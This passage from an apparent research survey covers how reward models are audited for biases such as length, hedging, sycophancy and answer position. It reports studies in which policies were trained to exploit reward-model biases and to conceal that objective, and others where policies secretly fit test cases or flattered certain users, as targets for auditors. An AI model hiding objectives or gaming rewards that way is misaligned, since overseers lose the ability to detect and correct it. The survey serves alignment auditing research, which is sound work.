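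The DeBERTa model did not distinguish correct from wrong solutions when they were about equally long, so its 83.7 per cent comes from length. Padding made the four newer models less accurate, though they still scored the correct solution higher more often than not. The Allen Institute model scored the shorter, wrong solution higher on 44 per cent of questions, up from 19 per cent without padding.

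Fein and colleagues explain this as an overcorrection by the developers of the newer models, who seem to have gone too far in curating their training data to remove a preference for long answers. The padding may also be partly responsible. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote it, with instructions to make each solution at least two to three times longer, and some of the results are probably muddled. A good reward model should score muddled solutions lower, but not below wrong ones.

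All four newer models penalise padding, yet all four tend to give higher scores to longer responses across RewardBench 2, and three also do so within AlpacaEval prompts. Both results make sense if the models reward content and penalise repetition, because naturally longer responses usually contain more. The 60.1 per cent that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured for longer answers also fits this explanation, since their longer versions sometimes added new facts.

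Pooling prompts also inflates the correlation between length and score. On the AlpacaEval responses, the correlation's average size is 0.32 when all prompts go into one calculation and 0.10 within prompts. Much of the pooled figure therefore reflects differences between prompts, which a policy can't exploit.

Some definitions of length bias exclude penalties on length. Kim and colleagues classify a reward model's choice by the content and length of the winner. They call the choice length biased if the winner is longer and its content is no better, but implausible if the winner is shorter and its content is worse. An auditor who followed these rules would not count the Allen Institute model's new mistakes as length bias.

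Differences in definition explain much of the conflict, but not all of it. On the same solutions, padding raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy by 34 points and lowered the Allen Institute model's by 25. Reward models differ in the sign of this weight, so an auditor can't assume that a new model's weight has the same sign as in older models.

Whether a correction for length bias appears to work can depend on how the bias is defined. Fein and colleagues tested a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) that estimates the relation between length and score over all prompts together and removes it. The pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, to 0.12. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, average accuracy was 61.2 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for the uncorrected models.

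### Hedging, the clearest underweight

In the written ranking that Fein and colleagues use, a hedged wrong answer should score at least as high as a plain wrong one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model scored the hedged wrong answer higher. The benchmarks are multiple-choice maths (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of 18 tasks (BigBench). The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four benchmarks, when the correct answer was hedged instead.

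| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Allen Institute | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |

In 19 of the 20 cases, the reward model preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged correct one on most questions. This was true of all five models on GSM8K-MC. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points.

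Nearly all current reward models prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, as their designers intend. But reward models also penalize hedging in wrong answers, where it should raise the score, so they underweight it there. One could equally say they overweight confident wording.

The penalty hardly depends on whether the reward model ranks the answers to a question correctly. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 99.7 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it got wrong. The exception is the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6 and 23.5 per cent. A designer would want roughly this pattern, and the result shows that a reward model can learn it, though it is unclear why it appears on this benchmark and not on the others.

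If a reward model scores an answer lower for hedging whether the answer is right or wrong, a policy will score higher on average by not hedging, even when its answer has only a one in ten chance of being right.

These figures count which version won, so they don't show how much a hedge lowers the score. The answers were also very short ("The answer is" followed by the option), so a hedge made up much of the text. It may matter less in a response of several paragraphs. RM-Mistral may even favour uncertainty that is stated precisely, which is one of six biases that He and colleagues suspected when they examined that reward model.

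There is some evidence that the penalty goes beyond one phrase. Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from each reward model and examined the RewardBench 2 pairs whose preferred response changed. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 257 pairs, the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40. The difference is small but statistically clear, and these were ordinary responses without the added hedge.

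Human labels are a plausible source of the penalty, given the dislike of uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in the hh-rlhf votes.

### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test measured how often reward models switched to a user's wrong suggestion on questions they could otherwise answer, a rate intended to be zero. The rate was 24 per cent for the Skywork Qwen 8B model, 31 per cent for the Skywork Llama model, 43 per cent for the smaller Skywork Qwen model, 58 per cent for the Allen Institute model and 63 per cent for the DeBERTa model.

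The Skywork Qwen 8B model mostly distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones, and agreed with 96 per cent of the correct ones. The DeBERTa model agreed with 60 per cent of correct suggestions and 63 per cent of wrong ones, which means that suggestions influenced it regardless of whether they were correct. The Allen Institute model accepted nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. This model and the Skywork Llama model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the large gap between them probably comes from differences in their training.

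Bharadwaj and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the reward models they tested preferred sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. But their prompts expressed opinions, and a reward model can favor agreement with opinions about as often as people do and still favor a response that accepts a user's wrong arithmetic. The evidence that reward models overweight agreement is strong for factual questions, but whether they overweight it for opinions depends on whether the designers accept the raters' votes as their standard.

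### Format, jargon and vagueness

The claim that reward models overweight lists is out of date, or at least too broad. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favored structure about as much as people did, and the bonus Wang and colleagues measured depended on the prompts.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice. The five reward models they tested agreed with the human choice on 20.3 to 50.7 per cent of pairs, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Four of the five favoured the response with the stronger style more often than the one people chose. The selection of pairs exaggerates this somewhat. If a well-presented response loses because of a careless vote, the pair looks like a conflict between style and quality, and a reward model that favours that response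 is wrongly counted as overweighting style.

RM-Mistral has the lowest score, 20.3 per cent. A completely different kind of test had already led He and colleagues to suspect that the model favours padding and polished language, which makes both results more believable. Liu, Miao and colleagues then edited its reward head to reduce its dependence on attributes such as length and confidence, and agreement rose to 56.1 per cent. Much of the low score therefore came from weights that a linear edit can change.

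There is less evidence that reward models overweight jargon and vagueness, since both findings come from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of four related reward models. Across all five features in that study, the models' preference rates differed from people's by 20.5 points on average. Retraining on pairs that penalized the features cut this gap to 10.0 points, so changing the training data reduced the overweighting but did not eliminate it.

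### Answer position and familiar style

When a user lists options in the prompt and asks which is right, few designers would dispute that the order of the options should have zero weight in the score. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between first and last place in a sentence listing the options and compared each reward model's accuracy.

On maths questions, accuracy varied with the position of the correct option by 37.2 points for the DeBERTa model, 24.3 for the Skywork Llama model and 18.2 for the Allen Institute model. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first. The gap depends heavily on the subject. For the Skywork Llama model, it was only 1.8 points on MMLU and zero on BigBench. This may be because position matters most when the reward model can't identify the right answer.

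Similarity to a particular language model's style is harder to interpret. Fein and colleagues measured how likely a response $y$ is under language model $m$, compared with nine other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x), \qquad s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

A high value means that the text looks more natural to model $m$ than to the others. Across 4,800 responses, most correlations between these values and the reward models' scores were weak, and on average the correlations explained about 1 per cent of the variation in rank. But the values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correlated positively with the scores of all five reward models, from 0.18 to 0.37.

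Fein and colleagues interpret the positive correlation between reward and a response's likelihood under Qwen2.5 as contamination, in which reward models score familiar phrasing higher. Differences in response quality could also explain it. The responses came from 24 language models, some much better than others, and if Qwen2.5 assigns relatively high probability to good responses, a reward model that didn't favor Qwen2.5's style would still show the same correlation. An auditor could test whether style affects the scores by having a language model rewrite responses in another model's style without changing their content.

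The correlations also offer little support for the idea that a reward model favours the model it was built on. The smaller Skywork Qwen model, built on Qwen3-0.6B, had a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style. The Skywork Qwen 8B model had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, lower than its correlation of 0.17 with Llama 3.1's.

### Prefixes and demographic cues

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He et al., 2025) studies whether the opening words of a prompt affect a reward model's preferences. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) summarises the result as a tendency to favour responses with certain query prefixes, and groups it with biases about identity. For example, an auditor might put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same question and check whether the winning response changes.

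Only differences between responses to the same prompt count, so with $x$ as the question and $x'$ as the question with the prefix, the quantity to measure is

$$\big[R(x',y_1) - R(x',y_2)\big] - \big[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big].$$

If this value is zero, the prefix has no effect on which response gets the higher reward. The intended value is zero for a question about arithmetic, but perhaps not for one about medicine, where the user's sex can change the right answer.

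Reward models for images show large demographic effects. Abdel Magid and colleagues left an image generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise the reward. The prompts were neutral, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the initial images showed people of a known apparent race. With ImageReward as the scorer, an average of 76.1 per cent of the Asian, Black and Latino subjects appeared White in the final images. With HPS, the average was 89.2 per cent.

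Any optimisation causes some change of this kind, so the researchers included a control score that rewards fine detail and uses no human data. Averaging their figures in the same way gives about 20 per cent for the control, 36 per cent for CLIP, and 20 to 21 per cent for the Aesthetic score and PickScore. The strong shift towards White subjects is therefore specific to ImageReward and HPS. PickScore instead raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 points for women and 7 points for men.

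The researchers also scored sets of images that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender, to test whether the scores themselves caused this. ImageReward and HPS ranked White subjects highest even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest", so they were not just matching White faces to flattering words. For occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs held mostly by men and women higher in jobs held mostly by women. The matched images sometimes differed in other ways, such as earrings or backgrounds. In the optimisation test, a CLIP encoder judged apparent race, and it may share errors with HPS, which is a fine-tuned CLIP model. But the same encoder also judged the control, whose rate was far lower.

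### Values that come from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model and appears to get some of its preferences from that model. In the token search by Christian and colleagues, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Love" highest.

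*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests whether this is a general pattern. It covers ten reward models, 54 versions of the question and 263 words that psychologists have classed as relating to agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the difference isn't just one family scoring certain words highly in any context.

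The difference was moderate, but it extended to the top of the rankings, where it could affect a policy most. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

To trace the source, the researchers treated the gap between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the ideal end point of training gives

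$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The reward that would turn one language model into another can therefore be calculated from the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to each token. Tokens that neither model would write can have huge ratios, so the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B is highest for "Freedom" and lowest for a formatting mark followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The agency and communion pattern also appears in the versions of Gemma and Llama before instruction tuning.

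The researchers then trained their own reward models from different base models, using the same data for each. The difference persisted when they repeated the comparison with data from other sources and in other amounts. This is the best evidence that the base model matters, because nothing else differed within each comparison.

It is less clear that this result is an overweight, because no designer has specified how much freedom should count against love, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary responses. The comparison does show that the preference labels did not determine the relative weights, so the choice of base model did. An auditor without an intended weight to compare against can still train two reward models from different base models on the same labels and look for features that they weight differently.

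### Benchmarks for known biases

Several benchmarks now test many biases at once. JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12, including length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete detail, gender and race. For each bias, the researchers take 500 pairs of responses with human labels, add the feature, and have a strong language model discard any pair in which the addition changed which response is better. They tested 7 reward models and similar scorers, along with 11 judge models, and found significant biases that varied considerably between models.

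The benchmark's main refinement is to separate bias from error. A scorer that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, because it missed a wrong answer. If it rejects "0.11 is greater than 0.9" but accepts "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", it is biased towards assertive wording. The benchmark therefore counts only cases that the scorer judged correctly before the researchers added the feature being tested.

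This also limits what the benchmark can find. In the paper's examples, the added feature is on the wrong answer, so a scorer that penalises the feature will look perfect. Such a test would not detect the Allen Institute model's penalty on padding, though the model loses 25 points when the padding is on the correct answer. To catch underweighted features, a benchmark also needs examples with the added feature on the correct answer.

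In RewardHackBench, the HARVE researchers' benchmark, the responses in each professional pair are nearly equal in length, so a preference for long answers can't explain the failures there. But some of the flaws in those responses are real defects, such as a missing caveat. A reward model that overlooks one may lack legal knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues would call an error rather than a bias.

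PreferenceHack, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), measures how well a reward model avoids a known bias after seeing some examples of it. Its six parts cover text and images, and each has 80 examples to learn from and 920 to test on.

### Judge models and rubric graders

Judge models share many of these biases and have some of their own. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic responses far more often than people or reward models did. The additional biases arise because a judge usually sees both responses and any surrounding text, whereas a reward model scores one response at a time, so their order can't affect its scores. Zhou and colleagues test three of these biases. A judge may favour a response because of its position, or be swayed by a claim in the prompt that 90 per cent of people prefer the second response. It may also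 treat a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two responses as a sign that the second corrects the first. An auditor can detect the position bias by swapping the responses and running the judge again, but has to remove the added text to detect the other two.

There is better evidence that policies can exploit biases in rubric graders than there is about which biases those graders have. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted one bias at a time in the judge behind a rubric reward, favouring certain words, a format, a tone, or self-praise. Policies learnt to exploit the word and self-praise biases on both datasets, and the reward kept rising while response quality stalled or fell. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it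 rarely produced the rewarded behaviour to begin with.

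## Tests of the methods on biases planted in advance

An auditor who finds that a reward model penalises hedging cannot directly confirm the result, because nobody knows how much a real reward model weights each feature. Agreement between two methods helps, but both may make the same mistake. To find out how often an audit goes wrong, researchers have to set up a case where they know the answer beforehand. They can add a preference to a scorer, or pick a feature that should have no effect and make it appear together with one that does.

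Few studies have tested auditing methods on biases planted in advance. Reber and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested ways of auditing a scorer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviours in policies and tested whether auditors could find them.

| Test | Object audited | What the researchers planted | Result | Main gap |
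|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues, vowels | Reward model | Typos in film reviews that start with a vowel | Only the double rewrite stayed near zero | True effect is zero |
| Reber and colleagues, length | Sentiment classifier | A link between long reviews and positive ones | Both rewriting methods stayed near zero | True effect is zero |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model with an added bonus | A preference for affirmative openings, headers or lists | Success depended on how common the feature was | Covers only the proposing step |
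| Anthropic | One policy | A habit of exploiting 52 fictional biases | Three of four teams found it | No reward model |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | 56 policies | One of 14 hidden behaviours in each | 22 to 58% of runs found it, depending on the tool | No reward model, no count of false alarms |

### Features that should have no effect

There is no obvious reason for a reward model's score to depend on whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues took IMDB reviews, added typos only to those that start with a vowel, and scored all the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Typos lower the score, so the naive estimate, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores, makes starting with a vowel appear to lower it too.

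GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch whether it starts with a vowel. One printed review starts with a vowel, has typos in 30 per cent of its words and scored −7.6. Its first rewrite starts with a consonant, has no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, still has no typos and also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −2.0 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but zero when the two rewrites are compared.

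As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. A made-up example shows why the first two estimates differ in size. Suppose 30 per cent of reviews start with a vowel, and typos lower the score of each of these by 2 points. The naive estimate is then −2. The single-rewrite estimate is −2 for the reviews that start with a vowel and zero for the others, which averages to −0.6.

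The length test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative, whose output should depend on sentiment and not on length. It used several samples of 9,374 film reviews, across which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length increased with this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew and the double-rewrite estimate did not.

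Nobody measured the true effects in these tests. Reber and colleagues expect them to be near zero. That is very plausible for vowels and slightly less plausible for length, because the classifier could have learned a slight association with length from its own training data.

More seriously, a method that always returned zero would pass both tests, so neither could show whether the double rewrite shrinks real effects, as it seemed to do for helpfulness in the HelpSteer examples.

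An auditor could check for shrinkage by adding a bonus to the reward model's score. Suppose every response with a list gets an extra 0.5 points, and the auditor estimates the effect of lists with and without the bonus. The two estimates should differ by 0.5, but they will differ by only $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4$ if the rewriter puts a list in 90 per cent of the versions that should have one and leaves a list in 10 per cent of those that shouldn't.

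Fixing typos is also an easy side effect to cancel, because GPT-4o nearly always does it, whichever direction it is rewriting in. A harder test would use a side effect that depends on the direction.

Reber and colleagues ran a third test on a general reward model, varying how strongly complexity and helpfulness were correlated in HelpSteer. The double-rewrite estimate stayed the same, while the naive estimate changed. But the true effect of complexity on that reward model is unknown, so the test doesn't show whether the double-rewrite estimate is accurate. An estimate that was always half the true effect would also have stayed the same.

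### Preferences added to a reward model

Wang and colleagues did plant nonzero effects. They chose three features that a short text-matching rule can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used one ordinary reward model as both the audited model and the judge. When a response had the feature, they added $b$ points to the audited model's score and subtracted $b$ points from the judge's, so the two were certain to disagree about the feature. They also added random noise to both scores to represent every other feature that might matter.

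They then checked whether a language model that read the sampled responses and their scores would propose the planted feature. For affirmative openings, it often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. At that level the scores contain hardly any trace of the bonus, so the language model was probably listing whatever stood out in the text. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Listing whatever stands out improves recall (the share of planted features that the method finds), but it makes a proposal very weak evidence that the reward model gives weight to the feature, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the tests that follow.

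How often the feature appeared in the samples mattered much more. The language model did best when responses with and without the feature were both common. If nearly every response has a list, lists can't explain why some score higher than others, and if almost none has one, there are too few examples to show a pattern.

Each point in these results is based on ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 72 per cent, and eight out of ten with anything from 49 to 94 per cent. The general pattern is believable, but the exact rates are unreliable.

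The test also stops after the proposing step. The later rounds and filters of the full search can drop a correct proposal, so it might miss more. But the full search also varies its candidates and can reach features that no sample contained, as it did with triple spaces, so it might find more. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair for visible formatting, but the test doesn't cover invented quotations or subtle flattery, which are harder to spot than a list.

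### The auditing game

The teams in Anthropic's test audited a policy trained to exploit reward-model biases, rather than a reward model itself. The researchers wrote a list of 52 fictional biases, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents claiming that reward models have these biases, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learnt a general tendency to do whatever the documents described as high-scoring. Finally, they trained it not to admit to exploiting the biases.

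Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to it, failed.

The successful teams found the small set of documents that described the biases, and could then read the list of biases there or ask the model for it. One researcher on the fastest team found these documents in 90 minutes by browsing the features of a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, with the same prompt, worked equally well. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real problem may not come from a clearly defined set of documents.

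The game provides very little evidence about audits of reward models. The teams chatted with the policy, asked it to rate its own sycophancy (it answered 8.5 out of 10) and wrote the openings of its answers. None of this works on a reward model, which only returns a number. A reward model's training data also consist of comparisons, with no documents stating that chocolate scores well.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the policy from Llama 3.3 70B. Their version was harder to catch than Anthropic's original. After training to conceal its objective, it almost never mentioned reward models, even when they had it write the user's side of the conversation or complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. These two techniques had revealed something in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original,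 respectively.

They also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the policy exploited different biases, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and a blind auditor might have overlooked the feature. They didn't run an auditing game and say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team.

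Their training set-up includes a scorer that is closer to a biased reward model. To build training pairs, they scored each response by the number of planted biases it exploited, with a language model deciding which biases applied. An auditor could test rewriting or a bias search on this scorer, since the weight it gives each bias is known, but they used it only to train the policy.

### What automated auditors miss

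In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the original game to a language-model agent. It solved the game in 13 per cent of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with hidden behaviours that include flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each policy and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many openings for the policy to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders added little overall.

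The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of policies and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. How easy a planted bias is to find in a reward model may also depend on how it was planted. Wang and colleagues added a bonus that applies in full to every response with the feature. A weight learnt from data can change with the prompt and the wording, so a method that finds the bonus may still miss a learnt weight.

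The agents sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, one policy secretly wrote code to fit the test cases, and the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Searches in which a language model reads scored responses could fail in a similar way.

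### False positives

An auditor who tests many features will find some effects by chance. Wang and colleagues' search ends with ten candidates on each of 20 topics, or 200 in all. If none of them affected the score, about ten would appear to raise it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The judge's verdict filters out few of these false positives if the candidates are faults that any judge would dislike.

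Wang and colleagues correct for the number of candidates, which limits the chance of one or more false positives to 5 per cent per topic. The correction also makes real effects harder to confirm. With ten candidates, an estimated effect has to be about 1.6 times as large to pass as it would without the correction. They accept that the correction may be too strict because they consider it more important to avoid false positives. In the final test, seven of the 17 candidates that passed were not significant for both the reward model and the judge. Without planted biases to check against, nobody can say how many of those seven were false positives and how many were real biases that the final test missed.

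Such corrections don't help when the edits are faulty, as the single rewrites were in the vowel test, or when a tool misleads the auditor. In AuditBench, one tool adjusts the policy's internal state to make the policy more honest. The adjusted policies often output false confessions of faults, the agent investigated them, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms directly, because a run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right.

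Reber and colleagues' vowel test suggests a simple way to estimate any audit's false-positive rate. The auditor can run the same procedure on features that should not affect any reward model's score, such as starting with a vowel or having an even number of words. At a 5 per cent threshold, about 5 in 100 of these features should come out significant. If 30 do, the rewriter is probably changing something else as well.

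### False negatives

A search that starts from sampled responses can miss a rare feature. If one response in 200 has the feature, a sample of 100 has only a 39 per cent chance of including it. Training can later make the feature common if the reward for it is high enough.

Averaging over prompts can hide even an effect as large as the Skywork model's bonus of 2.30 points for lists on how-to prompts. If 5 per cent of prompts are how-to questions and lists have no effect elsewhere, the average bonus is 0.115 points. Wang and colleagues' estimate for lists on 512 mixed prompts had a margin of ±0.14, so an audit of that size would probably miss the bonus. To detect the diluted effect as reliably as the original one, an auditor needs roughly $(1/0.05)^2 = 400$ times as many pairs. Testing each topic separately takes far fewer pairs, but it only finds effects in topics that someone thinks to test.

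Some policies in AuditBench have a conditional behaviour in which they give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had a tool that made the policy write messages from imagined users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic, the agent discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the policy and 14 of 16 on another.

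A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that separate the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench 2, with no reward model involved. In the benchmark's section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* notes that there may be no surface signal there, or that the search may be unable to express it. Planting a feature would help to separate these explanations, because if the search missed a feature known to be present, the problem would be with the search.

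### Why the search cannot see underweights

Wang and colleagues' search looks for features that raise the score but that the judge dislikes. Suppose hedging a wrong answer lowers the score by 1.2 points, and the judge prefers the hedged version in 80 per cent of pairs. The reward model underweights hedging, but hedging fails both conditions. The search would drop it before the final test, because each round keeps candidates at the opposite extreme.

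The search could find the same problem through the feature "states the answer without any hedge". This feature passes both conditions, because leaving out the hedge raises the score by 1.2 points and the judge prefers that version in only 20 per cent of pairs. But a language model comparing responses is probably more likely to mention what is there than what is missing. The more dependable solution is to reverse both conditions from the first round onwards, and look for features that lower the score and that the judge likes.

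Even the reversed search would miss a feature that the reward model favours, but less than its designers want. Wang and colleagues' planted test doesn't cover such cases, because the bonus always gave the two roles opposite preferences.

### Attribution methods have no such test

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test that plants a bias in a reward model and checks whether an attribution method finds it. Evidence from other models suggests such a test would be useful. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares methods that highlight the most important words in a text and finds that they favour different kinds of words and positions even on the same model, so at least some of the methods must add a bias of their own.

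Some studies have compared methods on the same reward model without a known answer to check them against. He et al. compared ways of explaining three reward models by testing whether edits changed the score as predicted. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of finding the parts of a network that matter to the score. Attribution calculates how many points each part contributes directly to the final score. Patching replaces a part's output with its output on a competing response, reruns the network and records the change in score. Across 64 parts, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

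Nadaf used one pair of responses for each of three categories, so the exact values are uncertain. Some disagreement between attribution and patching is also to be expected, because everything later in the network depends on the first layer. Replacing that layer's output changes a great deal, even if the layer adds little to the score directly. On one Skywork pair, for example, attribution ranked a part of the last layer highest, while patching ranked a part of the first layer highest.

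Nadaf's other results include a more worrying conflict between two methods of measuring how much the Skywork model weights each feature. One method compares the scores of paired responses. The other finds a direction in the network's internal state for each feature and measures how the score changes when the state moves along it.

| Feature | Paired responses (difference in standard deviations) | Number of pairs | Points per unit along the direction |
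|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | 3 | +0.91 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | 2 | +0.77 |
| Agreement with the user | −5.82 | 2 | +1.00 |

The two methods give opposite signs for all three features. Two or three pairs are far too few to trust, as Nadaf acknowledges. But the directions look doubtful too, because moving towards hedging also raises the score by 0.71 points per unit, almost as much as moving towards confidence. All the directions may share something that raises the score and has little to do with the features they are named after. If Nadaf had planted a preference of known sign in the reward model, the same comparison would have shown which method got the sign wrong.

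## From a measured overweight to what training produces

Even if an auditor correctly measures that a reward model weights length more than its designers want, it is unclear how much longer training will make the policy's responses. Training acts on the responses the policy actually writes, so a large weight on a feature may have no effect if the policy never produces that feature. Even a small weight can change most responses if the feature varies a lot.

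### How far a weight moves the policy

Lamparth and colleagues apply the formula for the ideal end point of training with a drift penalty, $\pi^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(R/\beta)$, to a simple case. Let the features $\Phi$ of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let the score be $g^{\top}\Phi$. The trained policy's features then have a density proportional to

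$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Phi + g^{\top}\Phi/\beta\big).$$

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma g/\beta$. The average of feature $j$ therefore moves by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k}\Sigma_{jk}\,g_k.$$

A feature's own weight counts in proportion to its variance, and every other feature's weight counts in proportion to its covariance with feature $j$.

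Suppose a reward model has a weight of 1 on quality and 0.3 on length, but its designers wanted no weight on length. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. Training raises length by $0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.8$ standard deviations. If the designers set the weight on length to zero, length still rises by 0.5, because the policy moves towards better responses and these tend to be longer. The weight on length would have to be −0.5 to prevent any rise.

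| Weight on length | Rise in length | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Removing the overweight makes the whole reward weaker relative to the penalty, so the policy moves less and quality rises less than it does with the overweight (last column). If the designers lower $\beta$ to 0.85, the policy moves as far from the starting model, measured by the drift penalty, as it did before the correction. Quality then rises by 1.18 and length by 0.59, which is slightly more quality and less length than the overweighted reward gives for the same drift.

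When a feature is either present or absent, and is unrelated to everything else in the score, training multiplies its odds by $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is its weight in points. If 30 per cent of responses contain a list and a list adds 0.3 points, training raises that share to 37 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and to 90 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$.

Triple spacing added 1.00 to 1.27 points to answers about political opinions, but a policy may almost never write that way. If it does so in one response in a billion and the bonus is 1.27, the optimal policy would use triple spacing in about one response in 3,000 with $\beta = 0.1$, and in 99 per cent of responses with $\beta = 0.05$. Real training would probably not reach that optimum, because an optimiser can only reinforce responses that the policy has written, and a run that samples ten million responses has about a 1 per cent chance of producing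 one with triple spacing. The bias could still matter if triple spacing entered the policy's training data some other way.

### How much of a gain is length?

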